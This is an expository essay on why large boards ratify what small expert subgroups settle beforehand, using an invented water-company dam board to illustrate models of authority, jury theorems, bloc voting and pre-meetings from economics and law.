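# How Larger Boards Defer to Small Informed Subgroups

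## The pattern and how to recognise it

Boards and committees usually give each member an equal vote, even when a few members understand the matter far better than the rest. On many boards, those few agree on an answer before the meeting and bring it to the full board, which approves it. Economists usually discuss this pattern under the heading of authority, and lawyers under the heading of deference. It matters for any institution that relies on a large board to check a small group of experts, from central banks to the committees that oversee safety at AI companies.

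In an invented example, a water company's fifteen-member board must decide whether to rebuild an ageing dam's spillway, lower the reservoir, or do nothing for five years. Only three members know about dams. The chief engineer and the safety director sit on the board for as long as they hold their jobs, and a retired hydrologist has a permanent seat under the company's charter. The other twelve serve two-year terms. On Tuesday evening the three meet in the engineer's office, argue for a couple of hours, and write a page and a half recommending that the company rebuild the spillway. At Wednesday's board meeting, the other twelve are given the text, somebody asks about cost, and the board approves it unanimously without changing a word.

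The fifteen are the full board, whose vote makes the decision valid. The three are an informed subgroup, meaning a few board members, or a committee of the board, who know more about the matter than the rest.

The pattern has five features. The first is *small size*, since three people can finish in an evening an argument that would usually take fifteen people longer. The second is *better information*, often of a kind that the three cannot easily pass on. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, use the term "specific information" for detailed information that is costly to transfer between people. The engineer could give every director the inspection reports, but not her twenty years of experience reading them. The third is *standing seats*, which people hold permanently or by virtue of an office. Their holders were there for the last decision about the dam and will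 be there for the next one, when most of the twelve will have left.

*Pre-agreement* means that some members settle a position before the formal meeting, here at an unminuted gathering called a pre-meeting. Three people who bind themselves to vote the same way also have more influence than three who vote separately. All that remains is *ratification*, the full board's formal vote to approve what the smaller group has settled.

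Fama and Jensen break a decision into initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation and monitoring. They argue that when the people who run an organisation do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, it needs to keep ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation, so that nobody has sole control of a decision from start to finish. In the dam case, the engineer helped to write the proposal and will oversee the building. If the twelve merely followed her, she and her two colleagues in effect ratified the proposal as well, and the roles were separate only formally.

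### Deference and three things that resemble it

Why did the twelve vote yes? The minutes would look the same under several quite different answers.

Deference is one of them. A member defers when she votes for the subgroup's position because the subgroup holds it, not because of her own judgement about dams. Dotan (2019), in *Deference and Disagreement in Administrative Law*, a study of how American courts treat the decisions of government agencies, describes two kinds of deference. In "disagreement deference" the director has read the page and a half and would have preferred to lower the reservoir, but votes for the spillway because the experts want it. In "avoidance deference" she lacks the time or training to form a view, so she trusts the three. She can still reject a plan that wrecks the budget or breaks a standing instruction, since, as Dotan points out, that doesn't require knowing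 what a good plan looks like.

Delegation formally hands over a decision, whereas a deferring board keeps the right to say no and does not use it. If the board had resolved in January that the three would decide everything to do with the dam, it would not have voted on Wednesday. In practice, a board has hardly delegated a decision if it can and would take it back as soon as it dislikes the result. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, a survey of the economic theory, note that someone who delegates to a committee may be tempted to overrule it afterwards, and that it helps if he does not watch how the committee reached its decision.

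The twelve may also have agreed rather than deferred, if each of them studied the options and concluded that the spillway was best. Dotan gives the example of a school principal who tells her assistant that his plan for a chemistry lab is excellent, that she concurs with all of it, and that she therefore defers to him. Her claim to defer makes no sense, since she would have chosen the same plan anyway. It also doesn't matter how someone comes to agree. A director whom the engineer's arguments convince on Wednesday morning is agreeing, even if she walked in with the opposite opinion.

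Finally, members may vote yes out of fear. If the chair controls who gets a second term and everyone knows she wants the spillway, members who vote yes for that reason are submitting rather than deferring. Dotan separates deference from obedience partly by rank. Obedience presupposes that the person giving the order has power over the person who obeys, whereas superiors often defer to subordinates, as when an appeal court accepts a trial court's findings of fact. The distinction is not clean, because he also allows that a superior might defer to a subordinate who would otherwise be upset or resign. It helps to ask whether the twelve would have followed the chair even if she had known nothing about dams. If so, they voted yes because of her power rather than her knowledge.

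### The right to decide and control over the decision

The twelve had the votes to do whatever they liked about the dam, but the three effectively decided. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give the standard explanation, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Whoever holds the information has real authority, provided that the holder of the formal right is uninformed and the two sides' aims are close enough.

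The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks into the options and recommends one. One of the paper's examples is a board of directors and its management. Here, the full board is the principal and the dam experts are the agent. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one would be very bad for the principal. Both sides study the projects. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise its own probability, but each further increase takes more effort.

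If the principal has learned the facts, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent has learned them, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how close the two sides' aims are; in the simplest version it is just the probability that both prefer the same project. An uninformed principal does best to approve. If she picked blindly she might hit the disastrous project, and if she rejected everything she would get nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

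E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her own study.

The middle term represents the agent's real authority. He has no right to decide anything, but he gets exactly what he wants with probability (1 − E)·e. This requires little alignment between his aims and the principal's. In the basic model, the principal approves whenever α is above zero, because any positive average payoff is better than doing nothing.

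Suppose the full board understands the matter 10% of the time (E = 0.1), the subgroup understands it 90% of the time (e = 0.9), and the two prefer the same option 80% of the time (α = 0.8). Over 1,000 decisions, the subgroup makes 900 recommendations. The full board does not know enough to judge 810 of these, so it approves them. Of the other 90, which it does understand, it approves 72 and overrules 18. In total, 98% of the recommendations pass. The right to overrule changes the outcome only when both sides are informed and prefer different options, which happens in 18 of the 1,000 decisions.

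Several circumstances shift real authority towards the agent without a change in the rules. A principal who has too many matters to decide studies each one less. Urgency has the same effect. In Aghion and Tirole's version with a deadline, the less time a project has left to pay off, the sooner the principal stops checking and approves it.

Board size also matters, but its effect can go either way. When several principals share the benefit of a good decision equally, each gains only a fraction of the benefit from her own study and is tempted to leave the work to the others. With a quadratic cost of study, Aghion and Tirole find that a larger group ends up less informed. But if a little reading is easy for everyone and anything beyond that is prohibitively hard, more readers make the group better informed. This assumes that one informed principal is as good as a fully informed group, which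 favours large boards because a director who has spotted a flaw still has to convince the others.

### Why a unanimous vote is weak evidence

We would expect a vote of fifteen to nil whether the twelve deferred, all studied the dam and agreed, or feared the chair, so we can't tell from the count which happened.

Dotan criticizes many empirical studies of courts for counting every agency decision that judges upheld as deference, though in some of those cases the judges presumably just thought the agency was right. Some of these studies explain the supposed deference by the political outlook that the judges and the agency shared. This compounds the error, because judges who share the agency's views have fewer disagreements on which to defer.

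The made-up board shows how hard deference can be to detect from minutes. Suppose a second board studies every matter thoroughly (E = 1) and shares its subgroup's preferences 98% of the time. It also receives 900 recommendations, approves 882 and overrules 18. An archivist with both sets of minutes could not tell the boards apart, even though the first board approved 810 proposals that it did not understand.

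The opposite error is to see hidden rulers everywhere. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, observed that the belief that a small group behind the scenes really runs things can take a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". Claims about boards can have the same flaw. If a unanimous vote counts as proof that the subgroup rules, and a contested vote as proof that it tolerates some harmless dissent, no vote could count against the claim. Anyone who says that a full board defers should be able to name in advance the evidence that would change their mind.

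### Five tests

The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the final count.

*Had the subgroup settled the decision before the meeting?* A dated draft that matches the final resolution word for word is good evidence that it had, and so is a letter in which one of the three calls the matter closed. A draft alone is not, since fifteen people need something written down to discuss. It also matters who took part. Li and Suen mention work by Caillaud and Tirole on proposers who build consensus by getting information to the key members of a committee. If the engineer had spent the week phoning all twelve directors outside the subgroup and answering their questions, Wednesday's vote would have been a formality, but the directors may well have agreed with the decision.

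The next thing to check is whether the full board got less information than the subgroup, or got it later. Late papers alone can force the board to approve a proposal. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. They also suggest, without formally modelling it, that an agent whose aims match the principal's has no reason to hold a proposal back, while an agent with different aims might. On that view, a late paper deserves more scrutiny than an early one, even though the board has less time to give it. Equal access is weaker evidence against deference than it looks, because directors can receive the complete file a month ahead and never open it.

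*How often did the full board amend or reject what the subgroup brought?* Frequent changes of substance are strong evidence against deference. Rare changes are ambiguous, partly for the reason the two imaginary boards illustrate. Aghion and Tirole also warn that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for self-censorship, because agents do not propose what they know will fail. If the three wanted to lower the reservoir but dropped the idea because the twelve would never accept it, the full board had real influence that a count of rejections would miss. An informed superior may also let small things pass to keep her subordinates willing to do the work, and save her objections for what matters to her. So the count needs to be sorted by importance and supplemented with some record of the proposals the subgroup abandoned.

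The most direct evidence of deference is a member voting against her own prior view. A director who argued for a lower reservoir in her diary on Monday and voted for the spillway on Wednesday has either changed her mind or deferred, and what she wrote on Thursday may show which. Dotan adds that the distance between the two positions gives a rough measure of how strong the deference was. But this test catches only disagreement deference. It misses directors who never formed a view, and they may well be the typical case on technical subjects. Finding few reversals therefore does not rule out deference on a board whose members did not do the reading.

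*What happened when the subgroup split?* Suppose the hydrologist disagrees with the other two experts and tells the full board so on Wednesday. If the other twelve directors had studied the dam for themselves, most would vote as they had intended. If they had been following the experts, they would no longer have a shared recommendation to follow, and might postpone the matter, ask for an outside opinion, side with whoever is most senior, or split their votes. Comparing cases where the subgroup split with cases where it agreed is useful because the people and the rules stay the same. But experts tend to split over hard questions, and a director with an independent view could sensibly hesitate on learning that they disagree, so the questions compared should be similarly difficult. Splits may also be hard to find, because the subgroup can settle many of its disagreements on Tuesday, before the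 full board meets.

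## When a less informed member does better by deferring

If everyone on the water company's board wants the same thing, a safe dam at a sensible price, members differ only in how likely they are to recognise the right option. A director who knows little about dams can vote as she thinks best, or vote with the three who know more. Which choice leads to the better board decision depends on how much more the three know and how similar their mistakes are.

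### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic result in favour of letting everybody vote comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group choosing by majority between two options, one of which is better. Each member picks the better one with the same probability p, independently of the others. As the group grows, its accuracy rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

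By majority vote, five members who are each right 60% of the time reach the right decision 68.3% of the time, and fifteen such members do so 78.7% of the time. A very large group can usually be right even if each member is only slightly better than chance. Estlund (1994) calculates in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that when 10,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time.

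Condorcet's members are all equally good, so equal votes make sense. For members who want the same outcome but differ in ability, Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, work out the best rule. It is a weighted vote, in which the vote of a member who is right with probability p counts in proportion to

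ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that she is right. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Adding up the weights on each side therefore shows which option is more likely to be right, given how everyone voted. (This assumes that the two options looked equally likely to begin with.) A member who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.405, one who is right 80% of the time has 1.386, and one who might as well flip a coin has zero.

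A member's weight depends only on her own accuracy, but her influence also depends on her colleagues. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three members who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The most accurate member outweighs the other two together, so she should decide alone. If the weakest member improves from 55% to 65%, the other two together outweigh the most accurate member, and the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote.

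### One expert and four others

Suppose a board of five has one expert who is right 80% of the time and four other members who are each right 60% of the time. If each has one vote, the board decides correctly when the expert and at least two of the others are right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8208, or about 65.7%. It also decides correctly when the expert is wrong but at least three of the others are right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.4752, or about 9.5%. The board is therefore right about 75.2% of the time, compared with 80% for the expert alone, so the other four make the decision worse by voting even though each is right more often than chance.

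With these weights, the board can use their opinions without doing this damage. Three of the others together weigh 1.216, less than the expert's 1.386, while all four weigh 1.622. So the board should follow the expert unless all four disagree with her. Paroush (1997) calls this the "almost expert rule" in *Order relations among efficient decision rules*. It is right 80.5% of the time, only half a percentage point more than always following the expert.

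The ranking changes with the quality of the expert. The other four are right 60% of the time in every row:

| Expert is right | Simple majority | Expert alone | Expert unless all four disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.3% | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| 70% | 71.7% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 80% | 75.2% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| 85% | 76.9% | 85.0% | 84.8% |

With a 70% expert, majority voting narrowly beats deferring to her. Deferring does better once she is right more than 72.6% of the time, and above 83.5% the other four should have no influence. On a larger board, the expert needs a larger advantage over the others, because a majority of moderately informed people is right more often when there are more of them. If there are fourteen others at 60%, she has to be right 82.2% of the time before following her beats an ordinary vote.

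All this assumes that somebody knows how often each member is right. Shapley and Grofman suggest using people's track records, or asking members to rate one another. Track records suit their example of predicting whether gold will rise or fall tomorrow, but are much less useful for spillways, since a company may face one such decision in a generation and never find out how the other option would have gone. The director probably can't tell an expert who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time.

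If the only two possibilities are that the expert is right 70% or 80% of the time, a less informed member should lean towards deferring. Deferring to a 70% expert makes the board 1.7 percentage points less likely to be right than voting would, while voting instead of deferring to an 80% expert makes it 4.8 points less likely. The largest loss, 8.3 points, comes from deferring to someone who knows no more than everybody else.

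### When the experts make the same mistakes

The dam board has three experts, which should strengthen the case for following them. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time, each of the other twelve members is right 60% of the time, and all fifteen judge independently. A majority vote of the three experts is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a majority vote of all fifteen, so the twelve do better to defer.

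But the three experts are hardly independent. They read the same inspection reports, two of them work in the same building, and they spent Tuesday evening persuading one another. In the extreme case, whatever misleads one of them misleads all three, so following them is right 80% of the time, the same as following a single expert. An ordinary vote of all fifteen members, with the three always voting alike, is right 84.2% of the time. Deferring is now about four points worse than voting, whereas it was two points better when the three were assumed to be independent.

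If the three experts share a single judgement some of the time and judge independently the rest of the time, deferring loses its advantage once they share a judgement in about 35% of cases, which makes the correlation between their errors about 0.35. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports that J experts whose errors have correlation ρ are worth only J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth one and a half. The formula applies to numerical estimates rather than votes, but it shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra experts. Shapley and Grofman advise treating members with correlated judgements as a single voter, weighted according to that voter's accuracy.

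The comparison also favors the twelve by assuming that each forms her opinion independently. If they all relied on the same newspaper article, they share one opinion, which is right 60% of the time. Because they outnumber the three experts, an ordinary vote would also be right only 60% of the time. Shared errors among the experts weaken the case for deference only if the rest of the board has separate sources of information.

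Deference can destroy the independence of members' votes. As Estlund points out, voters who faithfully copy a leader who is right 70% of the time are also right 70% of the time, and they are all wrong together. He argues that partial deference can preserve independence. In his example, two voters who are each right 55% of the time begin to lean on a leader who is right 80% of the time. Their accuracy rises to 60%, but whether one is right still doesn't affect the probability that the other is, so the jury theorem continues to apply.

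The example proves that this is possible, but its voting pattern is odd. The two followers always agree with each other when the leader is wrong, and they disagree more often than they would by chance when he is right. Simple copying doesn't produce this pattern. Suppose each member of a large board copies the leader some of the time and otherwise votes on her own view, which is right 60% of the time. If she copies him one time in six, she is right in only half the cases where he is wrong. If members copy more than that, a large board will repeat almost all of the leader's mistakes.

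### The swing voter's curse

A director controls her own vote but not the board's voting rule. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) ask how someone in her position should vote. Her vote matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome given how the others vote. She should therefore ask what would have to be true for her vote to be pivotal, and vote as if that were true.

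Their example has a status quo and an alternative, which may be expensive or cheap to carry out. Everyone prefers the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. The uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is expensive. At least one voter knows the truth, but nobody knows how many do.

Suppose first that all the uninformed members rely on the 90% figure and vote for the status quo. If the alternative is expensive, the informed members vote for the status quo too, and no single vote matters. An uninformed member's vote can be pivotal only if someone else votes for the alternative, and only informed members do that, when they know it is cheap. So an uninformed vote for the status quo can change the result only when the alternative is cheap and the vote is therefore wrong.

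If the uninformed members all vote for the alternative, their votes can be pivotal only when informed voters have chosen the status quo. Informed voters do that only when the alternative is expensive, so each uninformed member has reason to vote for the status quo instead.

Uninformed voters can do better by abstaining, which leaves the decision to the informed. If only one voter is informed and the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter can change the result only by voting against the informed one. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove a more general version, in which some voters are partisans who ignore the evidence. In their version, an uninformed voter who cares about the evidence and is torn between the two options does strictly better to abstain, even if voting is no burden. Informed votes tend to put the right option ahead, so an option that trails by one vote is more often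 the wrong one. A random vote that creates a tie therefore usually helps the wrong option.

Uninformed votes can make a small board's decisions much less accurate. If two members who vote by flipping a coin join an expert who is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 65% of the time.

The curse also affects people who know something. In the model of *Aggregating Information by Voting*, every citizen has some evidence favoring one side, yet many ignore it and abstain. Suppose three of the four ordinary members of the five-member board defer to the 80% expert, and the fourth is deciding whether to vote. Her vote can change the result only when she disagrees with the expert, and the expert is right in 73% of those cases, so she should abstain.

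But if the other three do vote, she should too, because her vote raises the board's accuracy from 72.0% to 75.2%. So two patterns are stable, one where everybody votes and one where everybody else defers to the expert, and a board may settle into the worse one. If the expert is right 70% of the time, the board is right 71.7% of the time when everybody votes and 70% when the others defer. But if only one of them stops deferring, accuracy falls to 65%, so nobody has a reason to go first. Morton and Tyran (2011) found in *Let the experts decide?* that laboratory committees also leave decisions to experts when general voting would be better.

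Board members rarely abstain, so deferring on a board usually means voting with the experts. This has the same result as abstaining, provided that the others know what the experts think. In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, Mukhopadhaya (2003) lets uninformed jurors follow the majority of the informed ones. Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, object that jurors who vote at the same time cannot see how the informed ones are voting. On the dam board, the page and a half that the three experts wrote on Tuesday solves this problem. But when the other twelve members copy the experts, the minutes record a vote of fifteen to nil, whereas abstentions would have left it at three to nil and shown readers how few people had judged the matter.

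### Why the other members don't read the papers

So far we have assumed that each member's knowledge is fixed. But a director can learn more about dams by reading the file, and if all twelve did so, the board might not need to defer. However, each is tempted to leave the reading to the others, as in Aghion and Tirole's version with several principals. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, describes what members learn as a public good that a committee will gather too little of.

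In the model that Mukhopadhaya introduced, and that Bag and colleagues develop, a juror who ignores the trial has no evidence of her own. One who pays attention gets a private signal, evidence that points to the right verdict with probability q. When her vote is pivotal, attention improves her chance of being right from one half to q. When it isn't, attention changes nothing. The gain from paying attention is therefore

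(q − ½) × the probability that her vote is pivotal,

and she pays attention only if this exceeds the cost to her.

Suppose the other members vote at random, with each option equally likely. On a board of five, a member is pivotal if the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. On a board of fifteen, the other fourteen must split seven against seven, and the chance is about 21%. If reading the file would make the director right 75% of the time instead of 50%, it raises the board's chance of deciding correctly by 9.4 percentage points on the smaller board and 5.2 on the larger. If she values the reading time as much as a 7-point improvement, she reads the file on a board of five but not on a board of fifteen.

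These numbers overstate the value of reading, because random voting makes ties more likely than almost any other voting pattern would. If the others have all studied the matter and are each right 75% of the time, they tend to agree, so her chance of casting the deciding vote is only 21% on the board of five and under 3% on the board of fifteen.

If the others defer, the chance that her vote decides the outcome falls towards zero. Fourteen members will vote for the spillway whatever she has read, so she can only choose whether the count is fifteen to nil or fourteen to one. She gains nothing by studying, so she defers too, and the other eleven can reason in the same way. Deference sustains itself because it keeps the twelve uninformed, and deferring is sensible while they are uninformed.

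Mukhopadhaya concludes that a larger jury may reach worse verdicts than a smaller one, contrary to what Condorcet's theorem suggests. Bag and colleagues recalculate the case in which an attentive juror is right 75% of the time and the burden of being attentive equals a tenth of the value of a correct verdict to her. If a jury with no attentive members counts as a complete failure, a jury of three is the most accurate. If it has an even chance of being right, accuracy falls steadily as the jury grows from one member to twelve.

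They also find stable arrangements, closer to the dam board, in which a few jurors each pay attention with some probability and the rest never do. Adding more jurors who never pay attention then leaves accuracy unchanged. On this account, the twelve directors neither harm nor improve the decision.

A group can divide into experts and followers even when its members start out identical. In *Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022), some citizens are appointed at random to a small committee. The committee votes first, and its members receive payments that depend on how lopsided the vote is. Everyone else then votes knowing the result, and the votes from both rounds count. Anyone may gather information, but only the committee members do, and the other citizens "simply validate" the committee's choice.

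An obvious objection to this reasoning is that directors talk to each other. A director who finds a flaw in the spillway plan can explain it to the other members and perhaps change seven votes, so reading is worth more to her than her chance of casting the deciding vote would suggest. Gersbach and colleagues assume that members don't communicate, which they consider reasonable for anonymous scientific reviewers but which doesn't fit a boardroom. Directors also read because they dislike looking foolish or worry about being liable if the dam fails. The models give good reason to expect less reading on larger and more deferential boards, but they don't show that nobody reads.

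Changing the voting rule can encourage members to gather evidence. Li and Suen show that a committee can do this by committing in advance to a stricter standard of proof for the option it already favours. The board will then sometimes reject a plan that the evidence, on balance, supports, but the extra effort can be worth that loss. Persico shows that requiring a large majority, or unanimity, to overturn the status quo can be the best rule only if each member's information is accurate enough.

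### What standing seats add

The jurors in these models are identical, so the mathematics doesn't determine which of them will be attentive. On a board with standing seats, differences in experience may determine it. The chief engineer worked through the last spillway decision and can get through a new inspection report in an evening, while a director in her second month may need a weekend to learn the vocabulary. Suppose the engineer would give up the evening for a improvement of at least 3 points in the decision, and the director would give up the weekend only for at least 7. On a board of fifteen, where reading improves the decision by at most about 5 points, the engineer reads and the director does not.

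The engineer's knowledge also stays useful for longer, because she serves beyond the directors' two-year terms. This gives her more reason to study each time, and each round of study makes the next one easier, so the knowledge gap between her and the twelve directors keeps growing.

Long service can make an expert accurate enough that the board does better by deferring to her than by voting. In the five-member example, voting works slightly better than deferring to an expert who is right 70% of the time. If years in a standing seat raise her accuracy to 80%, while the other members come and go and are right 60% of the time, deferring becomes clearly better. But three experts who have handled every dam decision together for ten years have probably come to make the same mistakes, and the other twelve members, who have not studied dams, would have trouble noticing them.

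## How agreement before the meeting multiplies a small group's votes

If the three dam experts settle their differences on Tuesday and vote together on Wednesday, they will have more influence than three ordinary members, even if nobody else on the board trusts them. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, calculated the size of this effect in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946). He considered a bloc, a group of members committed to voting the same way, among voters who don't care about the question and vote at random.

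Random votes mostly cancel out. When n people toss coins, the gap between yes and no votes has a standard deviation of √n, so among 10,000 indifferent voters it is typically around 100. A bloc of r members loses only if the coin-tossers happen to go against it by more than r. Its chance of winning is therefore about

Φ(r/√n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 50% at zero, 84% at one and 98% at two. A bloc of 100 among those 10,000 voters gets its way about 84% of the time, although it casts only 1% of the votes.

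On a board of fifteen, a lone member is on the winning side if at least seven of the other fourteen happen to vote with her, which happens 60.5% of the time. A bloc of three needs only five of the remaining twelve and wins 80.6% of the time. A bloc of five needs three of the remaining ten and wins 94.5% of the time. Penrose's approximation gives 60.5%, 80.7% and 94.3%, so it is close to the exact figures even for small boards.

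The pact accounts for only part of this. If the engineer, the safety director and the hydrologist all prefer the spillway, they will cast three votes for it whether or not they met on Tuesday. When they split two to one, the pact commits the third to vote with the other two, which raises the pair's chance of prevailing from 61.3% to 80.6%.

The outvoted expert has to vote against her own view, but she may still gain from belonging to the group. Suppose all fifteen board members start with random opinions, and the three experts then vote together for whatever at least two of them prefer. The chance that a given expert's opinion decides the board's choice rises from 20.9% to 30.6%. The chance for each of the twelve outsiders falls to 16.1%, and the average over all fifteen members falls to 19.0%. Gelman and Katz, writing about the US Electoral College, prove that when everyone votes at random,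 forming a coalition makes its members' votes more decisive but lowers the average for the whole electorate.

### Caucuses inside caucuses

Three members can do better than 81% if they get others to accept binding majority votes in smaller groups. Suppose eight of the fifteen directors form a caucus and promise to vote on Wednesday for whatever most of them want. Five of the eight have already made the same promise to one another, and so have three of those five. The three agree on the spillway and outvote the other two in the group of five. The five then outvote the other three in the caucus, and the eight outvote the other seven on the board.

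The three now win every time. Even when twelve of the fifteen directors oppose the spillway, the board approves it by eight votes to seven.

This is arithmetically possible but would be hard to sustain in practice. The two directors who lose in the group of five have good reason to leave once they notice that the same three always win. The twelve could also form their own caucus. The scheme lasts longest if the people in each outer group don't know about the inner one, or if they agree with the three often enough not to mind. It also depends on people keeping promises that no board rule enforces.

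### When the other members are not tossing coins

Penrose's figures assume that directors vote at random, which they don't. One defence is that this assumption isolates the power members get from the voting rule alone, regardless of their preferences. Measuring that power is reasonable, but the figures don't predict how often a real bloc will win.

If each of the twelve has only a 30% chance of favouring the spillway, the bloc of three wins 27.6% of the time instead of 80.6%. If the twelve all follow the same newspaper article, which is equally likely to favour or oppose the spillway, the bloc wins only half the time, the same as if its three members had not voted.

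Deference pushes the figures the other way. If two of the twelve always follow the experts, for the reasons that make following sensible for uninformed members, the bloc of three in effect becomes a bloc of five:

| Chance that each independent member favours the bloc's option | Bloc of three wins, no followers | Bloc of three wins, two followers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.6% | 61.7% |
| 40% | 56.2% | 83.3% |
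| 50% | 80.6% | 94.5% |
| 60% | 94.3% | 98.8% |

With five followers, the three experts have eight votes and cannot lose. When this many members defer, the pact mainly gives them a single recommendation to follow.

### Why experts hide their disagreements

Penrose assumed that the members of a bloc vote together. Swank and Visser (2007), in *Is Transparency to no avail?*, explain why a group of experts might want to agree in private and keep to the agreement in public, even when it isn't binding. They describe their model as the first formal analysis of pre-meetings.

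A committee must choose between the status quo, which is worth zero, and a project worth p + μ. The uncertain part, μ, is equally likely to be +h or −h. Because p is negative, the project is worth less than the status quo on average, but h is large enough to make it worthwhile if μ is +h. Each member receives a private signal, good or bad, about μ. Competent members always receive the correct signal, while the others' signals are no more accurate than a coin toss. Members know only the probability that they are competent.

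All members want the decision that is best for the public. But member i also cares about her reputation, the probability that the public assigns to her being competent, and gives it a weight λᵢ that differs from member to member. Her payoff is

p + μ + λᵢ × her reputation

if the project goes ahead, and λᵢ × her reputation if it does not. The public sees the decision but doesn't find out, at least for many years, whether it was right. That fits a spillway, which may wait decades for the flood that tests it.

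The public cannot check experts against the facts, so it judges them by whether they agree. Competent experts always have the same signal, so two who disagree cannot both be competent. Suppose the public gives each of two experts a 50% chance of being competent. It should raise this to 60% if it hears them agree and lower it to 33% if it hears them disagree.

Swank and Visser show that members of a fully public meeting would still speak honestly, because a member's honest opinion is her best guess at what the others will say, and matching the majority is good for her reputation. The committee would also make the best decision that its members' information allows. But the members could avoid the risk of visible disagreement if they all met beforehand, worked out the answer and then argued for it unanimously in public. A rule requiring public deliberation therefore gives them a reason to deliberate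 privately beforehand.

Once the public expects a pre-meeting, it ignores the show of unity and looks only at the decision. With two experts, the project deserves approval only if both signals are good, so an approval implies that their signals agreed, and their reputations rise to 60%. A rejection could mean two bad signals or one good and one bad, and their reputations fall to about 45%. The pre-meeting can't raise the experts' average reputation, which stays at 50%, but it does stop the public from telling a united committee from a divided one.

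The gap between 60% and 45% also distorts the decision. Suppose the two experts learn on Tuesday that they disagree. The project now has an expected loss, but approving it would make both of them look better. An expert who cares more about 15 points of reputation than about that loss wants to approve it. In this model, the distortion always favours approval, because the committee needs stronger evidence to approve a project than to reject it. The distortion is limited because the more often committees approve projects on mixed evidence, the weaker approval becomes as a sign to the public that the experts agreed, and the less it improves their reputations.

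### Which deals survive the formal meeting

A deal in this model consists of a threshold (the number of good signals the committee will require) and a promise that everyone will argue and vote for the result. Swank and Visser don't say how members arrive at the threshold, but it will lie between what the member who cares least about her reputation would choose and what the member who cares most would. Pre-meetings have no voting rule, so the outcome may depend on rhetoric, prestige, seniority or the ability to make trouble for colleagues. Some institutions have made the inner group official, as the Bank of England did with its inner committee.

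The agreement must also hold during the meeting. Breaking the united front damages every member's reputation, including that of the member who breaks it, so she will do it only to stop a bad project, and only if she expects to succeed. The member who cares least about her reputation is therefore the most likely to break the agreement. An agreement to keep the status quo should hold, because a member who wanted the project for the sake of her reputation would lose that reputation by breaking it.

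If fourteen members of a fifteen-member board support a project, a single no vote blocks it under a unanimity rule but not under simple majority. Under either rule, the rebel can speak up before the vote. If the members are ranked from least to most concerned about their reputations, the eighth decides whether the revolt succeeds under majority rule. If she votes no, so do the seven who care less than she does, leaving only seven votes in favour.

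An open objection threatens a deal more than a silent revolt at the vote does, even a revolt that members organised as they left the pre-meeting. Once a member objects aloud, the public knows that the experts disagreed, and approving the project no longer earns the full reward. The eighth member then has less to lose by changing sides than she did before the objection, when she would have given up the whole benefit of a united front.

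This is why the formal meeting still limits what members can agree beforehand. The worse the project, the more the rebel gains by stopping it and the readier the eighth member is to support her, so the dealmakers have to leave out the worst projects. Swank and Visser conclude that publicity can do some good even when everyone knows the real discussion happened earlier. The result may be less distorted than in a closed meeting under a formal voting rule, but it is harder to predict.

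A member who suspects a bad deal could also refuse to attend the pre-meeting. This usually helps less than speaking up. She doesn't learn what the others think, so she may damage her reputation by opposing a project they would have rejected anyway. Her absence can even backfire. In one of Swank and Visser's examples, a committee of five has agreed to approve projects on four good signals, although it should require five. If the one sceptic stays away and objects in public, everyone knows who had the bad signal. The other four look more competent than before, so they have more reason to approve.

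When the public eventually sees the outcome, members have a more innocent reason to meet beforehand. A correct forecast would raise a member's reputation from 50% to 67%, and a wrong one would reduce it to zero, so she wants to hear her colleagues' opinions before she commits herself. Swank and Visser find that pre-meetings are harder to sustain in this case, because members can foresee disagreements over what to do when the evidence is favourable but not strong enough.

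The model assumes that everyone attends the pre-meeting and tells the truth there, and that members differ only in how much they care about their reputations. These assumptions fit the dam board's three experts better than the full board of fifteen. The other twelve directors were not in the engineer's office and don't know how close the argument was, so they can't tell a good recommendation from one that the experts have stretched to protect their reputations. Only an expert can reveal the deal, but one who did so would have more leverage than in the model, because the twelve may all stop deferring at once when they hear her object.

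The laboratory evidence for the reputational part is mixed. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested an earlier, closely related model. Half of their subjects formed two-member committees that chose between a risky project and a safe alternative, and the other half judged how able the committee members were. As the theory predicts, the judges gave higher ratings to committees that chose the risky project. But committees whose pay depended on these ratings approved projects on conflicting signals no more often than the other committees.

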